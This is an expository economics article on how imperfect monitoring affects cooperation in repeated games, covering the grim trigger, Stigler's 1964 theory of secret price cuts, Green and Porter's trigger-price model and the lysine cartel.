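# Imperfect monitoring in repeated games and the collapse of cooperative restraint

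## Why repeated play can sustain restraint, and what monitoring means

People and organisations often agree to hold back from something that would profit each of them. Fishing crews limit their catch, and rival firms promise not to undercut one another. Courts will not enforce many of these agreements, and they would punish the parties to a price-fixing agreement. The agreements last because the parties expect to deal with each other again, so anyone who breaks one can expect a response. Economists study this with repeated games, models in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can react to what happened before. But players can respond to a breach only if they notice it. The theory of imperfect monitoring is about why agreements to hold back fail when breaches are hard to see, and how much poor visibility they can survive.

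The lysine cartel of the early 1990s faced this problem. Lysine is an amino acid that speeds the growth of pigs and chickens, and feed manufacturers buy it almost entirely on price. In June 1992 three producers met in Mexico City and agreed to raise the price, but could not agree on how much each would sell. According to Judge Kanne's appeals opinion in *United States v. Andreas* (2000), the price rose from 70 cents to $1.05 a pound, then fell in the spring of 1993 because each company could win sales by bidding under the agreed price and the others had to match it or lose customers. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) point out in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, sellers and industrial buyers typically settled prices in private, so a producer could not simply look up what a rival had charged. Late in 1993 most of the producers agreed on sales quotas. Each would telephone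 its monthly sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, the Japanese market leader, and a company that sold too much would buy from those that had sold too little. The price held at the agreed level in early 1994. The producers adopted quotas, reports and compensation together, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from a smaller temptation to cheat.

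A norm against AI delegation has the same structure. It forbids letting an AI system make a decision or do work that people have reserved for human judgement. People who follow it give up some speed or money, and others often cannot tell from the finished work whether anyone broke it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of such a bargain has two players. Each either restrains, keeping to the agreement at a loss to itself, or defects, breaking it for a gain. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) writes the payoffs as follows, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

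| | Other restrains | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g |
| **Defect** | 1 + g, −l | 0, 0 |

Here g is the extra payoff from defecting against a player who restrains, and l is the loss to a player who restrains while the other defects. Both are positive. The condition g < 1 + l ensures that two players do better by restraining together than by taking turns exploiting each other.

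Any prisoner's dilemma can be put in this form by subtracting the payoff of mutual defection from every entry, then dividing every entry by the gain from mutual restraint over mutual defection. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, use the example of two business partners who earn 2 each if both work and 0 each if both shirk. If only one works, that partner gets −1 and the shirker gets 3. Halving these numbers gives g = 0.5 and l = 0.5.

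Economists call a single round of the game in the table the stage game. If it is played only once, defecting yields 1 + g instead of 1 when the other player restrains, and 0 instead of minus l when the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Each player gets 0, although mutual restraint would give each of them 1.

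### Discounting and the grim trigger

Suppose now that the two players meet repeatedly, with no fixed last round, and that they care about later payoffs, but less than about present ones. The discount factor, delta, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away has weight delta squared, and so on. The discount rate is 1 − delta. Delta can represent a player's patience or the probability that there will be a next round. In the laboratory studies that *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys, a random draw after each round typically decides whether the game continues.

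The players might adopt a rule known as the grim trigger: restrain until someone defects, then defect for ever. To see when it works, take a player who expects the other to follow it. Restraining in every round yields

1 + delta + delta² + … = 1/(1 − delta).

Defecting yields 1 + g at once and then 0 in every later round, because the other player never restrains again. Restraint is worthwhile if 1/(1 − delta) is at least 1 + g, which rearranges to

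**delta ≥ g/(1 + g).**

With g = 0.5 the condition is delta ≥ 1/3. At that value, permanent restraint is worth 1/(2/3) = 1.5, the same as a single defection. With g = 3 the condition is delta ≥ 3/4, and at 3/4 both options are worth 4. If delta is the chance of another round, 1/(1 − delta) is also the expected number of rounds, so the condition is met only if the players expect at least 1 + g rounds together. That is 1.5 rounds when g = 0.5 and 4 when g = 3.

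No other rule does better in this game, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment available. If it cannot deter a defection, no milder punishment will. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example in which the threshold is 1/2. Below that, the only equilibrium is defection in every round, but at 1/2 there are many others, including permanent restraint.

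*War and Peace*, the economist Robert Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), includes a similar example. A player who normally receives 10 a year can take 100 once, after which her partner ensures that she gets nothing ever again. Her extra gain is nine times what she stands to lose each year, so g = 9 in the same formula, and cooperation is impossible if a dollar in a year's time is worth less than 90 cents today.

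In his example, the partner hurts himself by punishing, so once the grab has happened he would rather let it go. The grim trigger avoids this weakness. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect from now on can do no better than defect too, which makes the threat credible in the sense game theorists usually require (subgame perfection). That may not be enough. Permanent defection leaves both players worse off than a fresh start, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can talk after a breach may agree to drop the punishment. If they foresee this, the threat loses force, and in many games less cooperation survives.

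The open-ended horizon also matters. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to show restraint in it, because there are no later rounds in which to lose anything. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so both players defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the known end is far off. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance the other doesn't reason this way.

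### The folk theorem

The grim trigger is one case of a much wider result, the folk theorem. Suppose some pattern of play would give each player an average payoff above the worst that the others can force on that player. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers those payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst payoff that can be forced on a player is 0, because a player who defects never gets less. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had a clear claim to it. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, dates it to the 1950s, with traces in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and a 1959 paper by Aumann.

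The oldest version of the folk theorem left it unclear why anyone would carry out the threats. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, solved this problem for outcomes that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the stage game. In his strategies, which generalize the grim trigger, players keep to the agreed actions until someone deviates, then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, later covered the full range of outcomes with credible threats, but only for players who do not discount the future.

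Fudenberg and Maskin brought discounting back in. Holding a deviator to the worst possible payoff may also hurt the punishers, so they need a reason to do it. In the proof as Manea (2016) presents it in *Repeated Games*, the players keep to the agreed actions until somebody deviates, then punish the deviator for a fixed number of rounds. Afterwards, they switch permanently to actions that give everyone except the deviator a small bonus. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. With more than two players, this requires a technical condition, roughly that the players' interests differ enough for the group to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Friedman's simpler strategies are enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because the stage-game equilibrium already holds everyone to the worst payoff.

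The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will occur. With g and l both at 0.5, patient players can sustain a payoff of 1 each, but they can also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which one gets barely more than 0 and the other almost 1.33. Defecting for ever also remains an equilibrium, however patient they are. Sorin likewise writes that repetition "enables" cooperation, and that enforcing it is another matter.

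Experiments support him. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. The games were all prisoner's dilemmas in which players saw each other's actions, and some lasted only one round. By their seventh game, 49% of subjects showed restraint in the opening round where delta was high enough for restraint to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. About half the subjects therefore defected immediately even in games where restraint could have lasted.

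Part of the reason is that the condition above leaves out l. A player who is sure of the other's restraint does not risk restraining alone, but real players are not sure. If the other is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to defect always, following the grim trigger is worthwhile only when delta is at least (g + l)/(1 + g + l). In one treatment, with g = 1 and l = 8, restraint could be an equilibrium from delta = 0.5, but a player with those beliefs would need a delta of at least 0.9. Delta was 0.75, and very few subjects restrained. Cooperation rates varied widely among the treatments that met this stricter condition, so meeting it does not guarantee restraint.

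### Perfect, public and private monitoring

All of this assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did, which economists call perfect monitoring. Neighbours who agree not to park on a shared lawn have perfect monitoring, since they can all see a car on the grass.

Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal. For example, housemates who agree to use less heating might share one bill. They all see the same total, but a high total may mean that somebody cheated or that the month was cold.

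Under private monitoring, each player sees only their own noisy signal of what the others have done. For example, two café owners on different streets might promise each other not to offer discounts, but each sees only their own takings. A poor week could be due to the other's secret discount or to rain, and neither owner knows the other's takings.

Wolitzky's lecture notes match public and private monitoring to two standard market models. Monitoring is public when firms choose how much to produce and all see the same market price, and private when firms set their own prices and see only their own sales. The lysine producers were close to the private case before they began to pool their figures. Pooling gave them shared information, but it was only as accurate as their reports. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz, Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and another member,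 Cheil, later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures.

A public signal is one that all the players observe, whether or not it is accurate. The housemates' shared heating bill may reveal very little about who did what, but it gives them a common record, so they can start and stop a punishment together. The café owners have no such record, even though each owner's till may be quite a good guide to what the other café is doing.

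Wolitzky shows in his survey that, under perfect monitoring, larger groups need not be more patient to sustain restraint, as long as the gain from defecting stays bounded and mutual restraint remains clearly better for each member than mutual defection. He adds that perfect monitoring, already a strong assumption for a handful of players, looks extreme for a large population.

### What changes when signals are noisy

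With perfect monitoring, players lose nothing by using the grim trigger. Nobody defects in equilibrium, so nobody ever punishes, and the players may as well choose the harshest threat available.

Noise ends this. Suppose that the players see only a public signal, and that a bad signal comes up with probability q in a round in which everyone restrained. Call q the false alarm rate. The grim trigger now means defecting for ever after the first bad signal, and sooner or later there will be one. Restraint survives each round with probability 1 − q, so the expected discounted total is 1/(1 − delta(1 − q)). Multiplying by 1 − delta turns this into an average per round:

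(1 − delta)/(1 − delta(1 − q)).

Without noise, the average payoff is 1 at any delta. With a false alarm in one round out of twenty (q = 0.05), it is about 0.69 at delta = 0.9, 0.17 at delta = 0.99 and 0.02 at delta = 0.999. According to Wolitzky's lecture notes, the payoff falls toward that of mutual defection as delta approaches 1. Patience makes restraint easier to sustain under perfect monitoring, but with false alarms it lowers the payoff from this rule, because a very patient player puts nearly all the weight on the rounds after the breakdown.

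A milder punishment would waste less, but the players can't forgive every bad signal. If they are all following the agreement, they know that nobody has defected and that the bad signal was bad luck. But if they always let bad signals pass for that reason, defecting would carry no penalty, and each of them would defect. They have to punish at least some of the time even when they believe that everyone kept to the agreement, so a cartel whose members have all been honest can still end up in a price war.

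## Stigler in 1964: secret price cuts as a problem of detection

Economists had written about oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers, since Antoine Augustin Cournot's book of 1838, mostly by making assumptions about how each firm expects its rivals to behave. Cournot assumed that firms take their rivals' output as given, while Joseph Bertrand assumed that they take their rivals' prices as given and reached conclusions that contradict Cournot's. In 1933 Edward Chamberlin of Harvard argued that a few sellers would recognise their dependence on one another and all charge the monopoly price, even without an explicit agreement. *Oligopoly, Mutual Dependence and Tacit Collusion* (Chirat and Guicherd, 2021) explains that no seller in Chamberlin's model had any incentive to deviate. He expected the price to drop to the competitive level once there were enough sellers, but gave no way to calculate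 that number. Game theory might have helped, but *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) reports that by the mid-1960s many economists thought it a sterile branch of mathematics.

Earlier theories of oligopoly had explained prices by the number and size of the firms and the availability of substitutes. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, instead assumed in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that firms want to collude, and asked what stops them. The agreed price is above the cost of producing one more unit, so a firm that wins extra customers with a small secret discount makes money on each of them. In the language of the prisoner's dilemma, the discount is a defection and the profit on the extra sales is g. The firms therefore have to enforce their agreement, which for Stigler mainly means finding out who has cut prices. If they can do so only slowly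 and incompletely, they must either set a price not much above the competitive one, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to the part of the market they can watch. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, credit Stigler with the idea that secret price cutting is the main obstacle to collusion in an industry that newcomers cannot enter.

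A cartel can remove most of the temptation to cut prices secretly by fixing market shares, inspecting output and making members who sell too much compensate the rest, as the lysine producers later did. It can also assign each buyer to one seller. Both methods leave evidence for antitrust authorities, so Stigler asked how sellers could police an agreement without using either method.

### How a discount leaks out

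Suppose that a rival hears of any one secret discount with probability p. If leaks are independent, the chance that none of n discounts reaches the rival is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one does is

**1 − (1 − p)^n.**

With p = 0.01, a discount to one buyer has a 1% chance of being discovered. The chance rises to 63.4% for discounts to 100 buyers and 99.996% for discounts to 1,000.

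A seller who wants to raise sales by a tenth might need to cut the price for one supermarket chain or for a hundred corner shops. Rivals will probably hear about the discounts to the shops but not about the deal with the chain. Stigler concluded that sellers will often keep to the agreed price with small buyers even while they undercut each other for large ones.

The pattern still turns up. In *Using List Prices to Collude or to Compete?*, Cussen and Montero (2024) quote a member of a European cartel in sewing thread: "Only very small clients pay the prices contained in the lists." The member had reason to play down the lists, since it was arguing that they had no effect on competition. Cussen and Montero also studied eggs in Chile, where producers published their wholesale list prices in a national newspaper every Monday until the competition authority stopped the practice in October 2018.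 List prices, which most small shops paid, then fell by 15%, while the prices paid by large buyers such as supermarket chains fell by only 4%.

Large buyers thus had some protection, but the published lists seem to have raised the prices they paid too. Cussen and Montero attribute this to competition between chains and small shops. If the shops pay more for eggs, the chains make more profit, and the producers can bargain for part of it. The same could happen if the producers were competing, so the fall in prices does not prove that they had colluded.

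### Inferring cheating from lost customers

Sellers cannot rely on buyers to tell them about discounts. Some buyers reveal a low offer to get others to match it, but they learn to keep quiet if the seller then withdraws the offer. Others invent offers to test the sellers. A cheat who is found out may blame a disobedient subordinate. In Stigler's comparison with a detective story, "the man who murders the collusive price will receive the bequest of patronage." A discount is worth giving only if it wins business, and the cheat cannot avoid leaving that business as evidence.

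Customers also switch sellers for reasons other than secret price cuts. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, imagine 60 buyers who each roll a die every week to choose among six honest sellers. A seller averages ten sales a week, but gets fewer than ten in about half of all weeks and fewer than eight in about half of those, so several bad weeks in a row are only weak evidence that a rival has cut its price.

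Stigler quantifies this in his main model, which assumes that all sellers are the same size and all buyers are the same size. In an example with ten sellers and 100 buyers, each seller has ten regular customers, and each customer buys from the same seller again with probability 0.9.

- A seller expects to lose one of its ten customers in each round of purchases. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this number varies by chance, is 0.95.
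- The seller becomes suspicious when it loses more than one standard deviation above the average, which is 1.95 customers.
- If it loses 1.95 customers, each of its nine rivals should gain 0.22 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The seller suspects any rival that gains more than 0.66.
- An honest rival gains 0.11 customers from this seller in an average round. A cheat can therefore take about 0.54 more than that without arousing suspicion, or 5.4% of its own usual sales.
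- It can do the same to all nine rivals, raising its sales by about half.

Fractions of a customer make sense only as averages, so the method is rough when sellers have so few customers. Stigler estimates a chance of about 10% that luck alone produces both an unusual loss and an unusual gain by a given rival. Counting the possibilities directly for this example gives about 6%.

For S sellers, B buyers and a repeat-purchase probability of ρ, the undetected gain from one rival, as a share of the cheat's usual sales, is

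**[θ(1 − ρ) + √((S/B)(S − 2)(1 − ρ)(1 + θ))] / (S − 1), where θ = √(ρS/((1 − ρ)B)).**

The table gives some of Stigler's results in per cent.

| Repeat purchases | Buyers | 2 sellers | 5 sellers | 10 sellers | 20 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 400 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 100 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

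Once there are more than two sellers, adding others hardly changes the sales a cheating seller can take from each rival, so its total gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. With 100 buyers and 90% repeat purchases, that gain is about 4% of the cheating seller's usual sales when there are two sellers, 22% when there are five, 49% when there are ten and over 100% when there are twenty.

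More buyers make cheating harder to hide. Quadrupling the number of buyers roughly halves the gain from cheating, because chance variation in sales grows only with the square root of the number of customers. The gain rises when customers are less loyal, though each further fall in loyalty adds less. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, the gain from each rival rises from 4.2% to 5.4% when repeat purchases fall from 95% to 90%, then to 7.1% at 80% and 8.2% at 70%. Carlton and Peltzman note that smart buyers spread their orders around to make it harder for sellers to tell cheating from chance.

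New customers give a cheat another opening, since they have no usual supplier who would notice losing them. Suppose each year's new customers are a tenth as numerous as the old ones. In the ten-seller example, a cheat could then increase its sales by 17% through new customers alone before its rivals suspected it, even if they pooled what they knew, as long as they allowed for two standard deviations of luck. With twenty sellers, the increase would be 25%. Stigler adds that sellers can also look for a pattern over several rounds, since luck is less likely to favour the same rival repeatedly, but this helps much only if customers buy often.

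### Pooling information and the Herfindahl index

Sellers can limit a cheat's opportunities by pooling their sales information. In the ten-seller example, suppose the nine honest firms act as one large firm with 90 customers. They expect to lose nine in a round, with a standard deviation of 2.85. Any customer who leaves them must go to the tenth seller, so that seller can take 2.85 more customers than expected without arousing suspicion. That is 28.5% of its usual ten sales, compared with about 50% when the nine watch separately. Stigler's table gives 28.5, although his text has 28.9. He warns that pooling becomes expensive as more firms join, and that one of them may be the cheat. The lysine producers had this second problem with Cheil, whose reports were misleading.

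A merger would have the same effect as perfect pooling, so detection should be easier when a few large firms dominate an industry. Stigler used this to derive a measure of concentration. Suppose that a firm with market share s attracts each new customer with probability s. If N new customers arrive, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number it gets is Ns(1 − s). Adding this up over all firms gives

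**N(1 − H), where H is the sum of the squared market shares.**

H is the Herfindahl index, which is 0.1 for ten equal firms. If one firm has half the market and five others have a tenth each, H is 0.3, and the total variance is 22% lower than with ten equal firms. The formula is approximately the same for old customers who switch, though Stigler called the similarity superficial because only the version for new customers assumes pooled information.

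The index has long been used in competition policy. The US Department of Justice used it in its 1982 merger guidelines, and Carlton and Peltzman suspect this was because William Baxter, then head of the antitrust division, admired Stigler's work. They also point out that Stigler connected the index to the ease of detecting a cheat but never showed how ease of detection affects prices.

### Predictions and evidence

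Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who reveal the prices they pay, because the colluding firms can then detect price cuts. These buyers should therefore end up paying more. Governments often reveal prices by opening sealed bids in public and naming each bidder. Many government purchases are still made at competitive prices, and Stigler suggested this was because the government is seldom a large enough customer to repay the cost of colluding. He also expected collusion to be weak where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction. A client who builds one office block has no usual supplier, so the losing firms cannot tell whether the winner cut its price unless the bidding is open.

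By the same reasoning, buyers might be better off if prices were less visible. Carlton and Peltzman give the example of American freight. Regulators used to require truckers and railways to publish their rates, but since deregulation most freight has moved under confidential contracts. The evidence on price transparency is mixed. Cussen and Montero cite studies in which transparency raised petrol and cement prices, and another in which it lowered supermarket prices. One possible reason is that both sides of a market can use the information. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005) explain in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that it may help sellers coordinate, but it also helps customers shop around.

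Stigler mostly tested the effects of the number and size of sellers. Across 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates were about 5% above average where there was one evening paper and 5% below where there were two, after allowing for circulation. Among 345 radio stations in four Midwestern states in 1961, a 10% increase in the number of stations in a county was associated with rates only about 0.7% lower. Stigler thought these small effects fitted his theory, in which the number of buyers, the share of new buyers and the relative sizes of the sellers matter as much as the number of rivals.

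He also compared profits in 17 industries and found that more concentrated industries tended to be more profitable. The rank correlations between H and three measures of profitability ranged from 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. He saw no relationship when H was below about 0.25. He acknowledged that these results would support any theory in which competition increases with the number of firms.

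Stigler came closer to testing the new idea with 1939 data on eight steel products, which included actual discounts from list prices. Discounts were larger where prices varied more between transactions, as he expected if poor information encourages price cutting. He wrote that they were also larger where the industry was more concentrated, but his table mostly shows the reverse. The average discount was 8.8% for cold-rolled strip, which had the lowest H, and 3.2% for structural shapes, which had the highest. Across all eight products, the rank correlation between H and the average discount is about −0.55. His statement is probably a slip, since his theory predicts the pattern in the table.

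The steel survey also supports his claim about large buyers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that very large consumers got bigger discounts than small ones. One firm, which bought over 2% of all hot- and cold-rolled sheets, would not disclose its prices because it wanted to protect the mills that supplied it.

Stigler called his evidence fairly favourable but not strong support. Carlton and Peltzman are harsher, and with reason. Economists already believed that concentration raised prices. Stigler's new claim was about when sellers can detect a price cut, and most of his data did not bear on it.

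### What the theory left out

Stigler said little about what happens after detection. He expected rivals to match a cheating firm's price unless it withdrew the discount. But if the firms then return to the agreed price, the cheat keeps its gains and loses nothing further. To deter cheating, the other firms need a threat that is credible and severe enough, as Green and colleagues note. A price war hurts every firm in it, and Stigler gave no reason why any firm would start one.

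Stigler did not work out an equilibrium. His tables show how much business a cheat can win before its rivals suspect it, but not whether doing so is profitable. That depends on the size of the discount, the profit on each sale and the punishment. His rule for suspicion also runs into the puzzle described earlier. If the agreement deters cheating, the sellers should know that their lost customers are due to bad luck. Green and Porter later resolved this puzzle with an equilibrium in which a low market price sets off a price war even though nobody has cheated. Their model has public monitoring, whereas Stigler's has private monitoring.

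Stigler's calculations also leave out the cost of false alarms. Carlton and Peltzman point out that a seller who suspects cheating too readily may set off a costly price war. In the ten-seller example, each seller watches nine others, so there are 90 chances for a mistaken suspicion in every round. Stigler's rule produces five or six mistaken suspicions per round even if everyone is honest. If sellers waited for two standard deviations instead of one, there would be only about one every four rounds, but a cheat could then more than double its sales without being noticed, instead of raising them by half. Sellers cannot choose sensibly between these rules without knowing what a false alarm would cost them.

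## Green and Porter, 1981 to 1984: price wars without cheating

Green and Porter analyzed the cost of false alarms in a working paper dated January 1981, which *Econometrica* published in revised form in January 1984. They treated a cartel as a design problem, asking which rules bring its members closest to the monopoly profit when no firm will act against its own interest and none can see what the others produce. They noted that readers of Stigler tended instead to picture a cartel as a policeman who has to punish offenders every so often.

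### One price and an unseen shock

In the model, n firms sell an identical product. In each round every firm secretly chooses how much to produce, and then all of them see the same market price:

**price = θ × p(X).**

Here X is the firms' total output and p(X) is the average market price at that output. The demand shock θ has mean 1 and is drawn independently each round, and nobody observes it. A low price may therefore result from weak demand or from some firm producing too much. Monitoring in this model is public and noisy.

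Suppose two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the average price in dollars is 120 minus their total output in tonnes. A monopolist would sell 60 tonnes at $60. If the firms split that output, each sells 30 tonnes and earns $1,800 a round. But if one firm sells 30, the other does best by selling 45, which earns it $2,025. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only when both sell 40 tonnes. The price is then $40 and each firm earns $1,600. Economists call this the Cournot output. It is the equilibrium of the stage game and corresponds to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

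Green and Porter place four conditions on the industry.

- It is stable over time, so the firms can form accurate expectations of one another.
- Output is the only thing the firms choose. They cannot make their products different or divide the market by region, so they have no means of punishing one suspect separately.
- Everything except a firm's own output is public. The firms know each other's costs and watch the same price, so they always agree on whether a price war is under way.
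- The price is an imperfect guide to what the firms did. This excludes industries with a few publicly announced sales, such as contracts awarded by sealed bid, and industries with complete and current figures on market shares.

Where the last condition fails, a cartel can work without visible friction, and an outsider would see only monopoly prices. If firms have divided a country into territories, they will quickly notice any firm that sells in another's territory, so none does. Makers of high-voltage switchgear used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to bid low, and any firm that bid low out of turn would have exposed itself.

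### The trigger price

The firms agree on a restricted output for each firm, a trigger price, and a number T. They start by producing the restricted output and continue as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger. When the price falls below it, they all switch to the Cournot output for T − 1 rounds, regardless of the price during those rounds. Then they return to the restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger. Green and Porter accept that firms might arrive at such a scheme without talking, but think an explicit agreement is more natural because the firms have so much to coordinate.

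Let A be a firm's expected profit in a normal round, when everyone produces the restricted output, and C its expected profit in a round of price war. The false alarm rate q is the chance that the price falls below the trigger although every firm has kept to the agreement. At the start of a normal round, the firm's expected discounted profit, V, satisfies

**V = A + (1 − q) delta V + q[(delta + delta² + … + delta^(T−1))C + delta^T V].**

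The firm earns A in the current round in any case. With probability 1 − q the price holds up, and the firm is in the same position one round later. With probability q a war begins. The firm then earns C in each of the next T − 1 rounds and is back where it started T rounds from now. Solving for V gives

**V = C/(1 − delta) + (A − C)/(1 − delta + q(delta − delta^T)).**

The first term is what the firm would earn if the industry never colluded. The second is the value of the extra profit from restraint, A − C, after allowing for the delay and the interruptions. Frequent false alarms and long price wars reduce the second term.

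Green and Porter illustrate the frequency of price wars with an imaginary industry whose trade association circulates prices every week. The chance of a false alarm is 0.025 a week and T is 11. Normal conduct lasts 40 weeks on average and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time at war. They chose these figures to be close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

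With a weekly discount factor of 0.999, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5% a year, the formula implies that the firms keep 80% of the extra profit from restraint if they eventually end the punishment. Under the grim trigger, they would never return to the restricted output once the punishment began, and they would keep less than 4%.

### What keeps a firm from overproducing

A short war must still be bad enough to deter. Suppose one firm produces x in every normal round while the others keep to the agreement. Both its expected profit A(x) and the chance of a war q(x) now depend on x, and the firm picks the x that makes V largest. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

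**A′(x) = q′(x) × W, where W = (delta − delta^T)(A − C)/(1 − delta + q(delta − delta^T)).**

The left side is the extra profit from producing slightly more this round. On the right side, q′(x) is the resulting increase in the chance of a war, and W is the present value of the profit the firm loses in a war. The agreement holds only if the two sides are equal at the agreed output. If the left side is larger, the firm will overproduce.

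Take the two firms with 30 tonnes each, a weekly round and the trigger settings above. One more tonne earns a firm about $30. A war lasts ten weeks, but the firm would have lost about two of those to other wars anyway, so the war costs it roughly eight weeks of extra profit at $200 a week, or $1,600. The firm will therefore produce the extra tonne unless doing so raises the chance of a war by about 1.9 percentage points, from 2.5% to 4.4%.

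Whether it does so depends on the noise. Suppose the demand shocks follow a bell curve, and the firms always set the trigger to give a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If the standard deviation of the shocks is 5%, an extra tonne shows up clearly enough for the firms to hold output to 30.5 tonnes each, almost the monopoly level. At 10%, they can get no lower than 37.8 tonnes. Beyond about 12%, ten-week wars with these triggers cannot keep output below the Cournot level of 40. Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, a lecture for graduate students at MIT, explains that when prices are widely spread, a small amount of cheating barely raises the probability that the price crosses the trigger, wherever the firms set it.

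### Why wars must happen although nobody cheats

The firms all have the same information about the market, so when the incentive condition holds, each can work out that no other firm produces more than its share. They know a low price is due to weak demand, but they still start a price war. Once the others have switched to the Cournot output, a firm that kept restricting its output would lose money, so joining the war is rational.

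The firms can't all agree to overlook the low price, for the same reason that players can't forgive every bad signal. If the firms overlooked it, the right side of the incentive condition would be zero, and each firm would raise its output.

A simpler model, adapted from a textbook by Jean Tirole, shows without calculus that uninterrupted collusion is impossible, however patient the firms are. Two firms secretly quote prices to a customer, who buys from the cheaper one or splits the order if the quotes are equal. In some rounds the customer orders nothing, so a firm without a sale can't tell whether there was no order or its rival took it. Suppose that in equilibrium both firms charged the monopoly price in every round. Since a long run of rounds without orders is always possible, each firm would have to keep charging that price even after, in Ellison's version, a million rounds without a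 sale. Its rival could then undercut it in all of those rounds and take every order, so charging the monopoly price in every round can't be an equilibrium.

Interrupted collusion is possible if orders are frequent enough. Let q be the chance that the customer orders nothing, and suppose that any round in which a firm sells nothing sets off a war of k rounds, with prices at cost. Undercutting doubles a firm's profit for one round and makes the war certain. Ellison shows that it does not pay if

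**2(1 − q) delta − (1 − 2q) delta^(k+1) ≥ 1.**

The table applies this formula with delta at 0.95. Profits are expressed as shares of what the firms would earn if they could collude without price wars.

| Chance of no order (q) | Shortest war that deters | Profit kept | Profit kept if wars never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 rounds | 84% | 34% |
| 20% | 2 rounds | 73% | 21% |
| 30% | 3 rounds | 55% | 15% |
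| 40% | 6 rounds | 33% | 12% |
| 45% | 15 rounds | 18% | 10% |

One round of war never deters cheating, because the cheat gains a full round's profit today and loses at most the same amount tomorrow. Two or three rounds are usually enough. As false alarms become more common, wars happen more often and must also last longer, so profits fall quickly. In *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002) find that no war is long enough once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2 delta), about 47% here.

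They also let the firms use a random number unrelated to the market to decide whether an alarm starts a war. This removes the waste from having to choose a whole number of rounds. At q = 10%, the firms might fight for two rounds after about two alarms in three, or forever after about one in fifteen. Either way they keep 89% of the collusive profit. In general the share is (1 − 2q)/(1 − q), which does not depend on delta. More patient firms need fewer or shorter wars, but they also give more weight to the future rounds they lose, so the loss stays the same.

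When a low price triggers a price war, both firms believe that nobody cheated, and both would gain by calling the war off. Ellison says that firms have to commit themselves to fighting anyway, and the model assumes that they can. Farrell and Maskin's objection about players who renegotiate after a breach therefore applies with more force here, because neither firm has a breach to resent.

### Reading a price war

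Before this work, economists had two main explanations for a price that falls sharply, stays low for a while and then jumps back without any visible change in costs or demand. Either the established firms were trying to keep out a newcomer, or a cartel had broken down and its members had later restored it. Both suggested that collusion in the industry was fragile. Some concluded that the authorities had little reason to intervene, since market forces were already breaking up the cartel.

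In Green and Porter's model, price wars help hold the cartel together and recur for as long as it lasts. An industry with regular price wars may therefore have a working cartel, and it would be a mistake for regulators to leave it alone.

Price wars also help economists detect collusion. If firms could see each other's output, there would be no wars, so it could be hard to tell from the price record whether a steady price was collusive or competitive. When firms see only a noisy signal of each other's output, the same industry has collusive prices at some times and competitive prices at others, and economists can compare the two. Porter did this with the railway data.

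Ellison points out that in plenty of known cartels, a firm did cheat and set off a price war. It is much harder to show that nobody cheated, since firms cannot observe each other's secret output. High prices interrupted by wars fit the model, but a cartel that keeps catching real cheats could produce much the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, an economist needs evidence on what set off each war.

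The distinction has come up again with pricing software. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examines whether learning algorithms that arrive at high prices punish undercutting. Its audit tests whether the algorithms' response makes deviating unprofitable and whether carrying out that response is in their own interest. It does not require that they cut prices only after a deviation, because a trigger strategy can start a price war when nobody has deviated.

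### How much to restrict output

Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, worked out how the firms should choose the restricted output, the trigger price and the length of the wars, which have so far been treated as fixed. He found that the best cartel generally produces more than the monopoly output, even in normal rounds.

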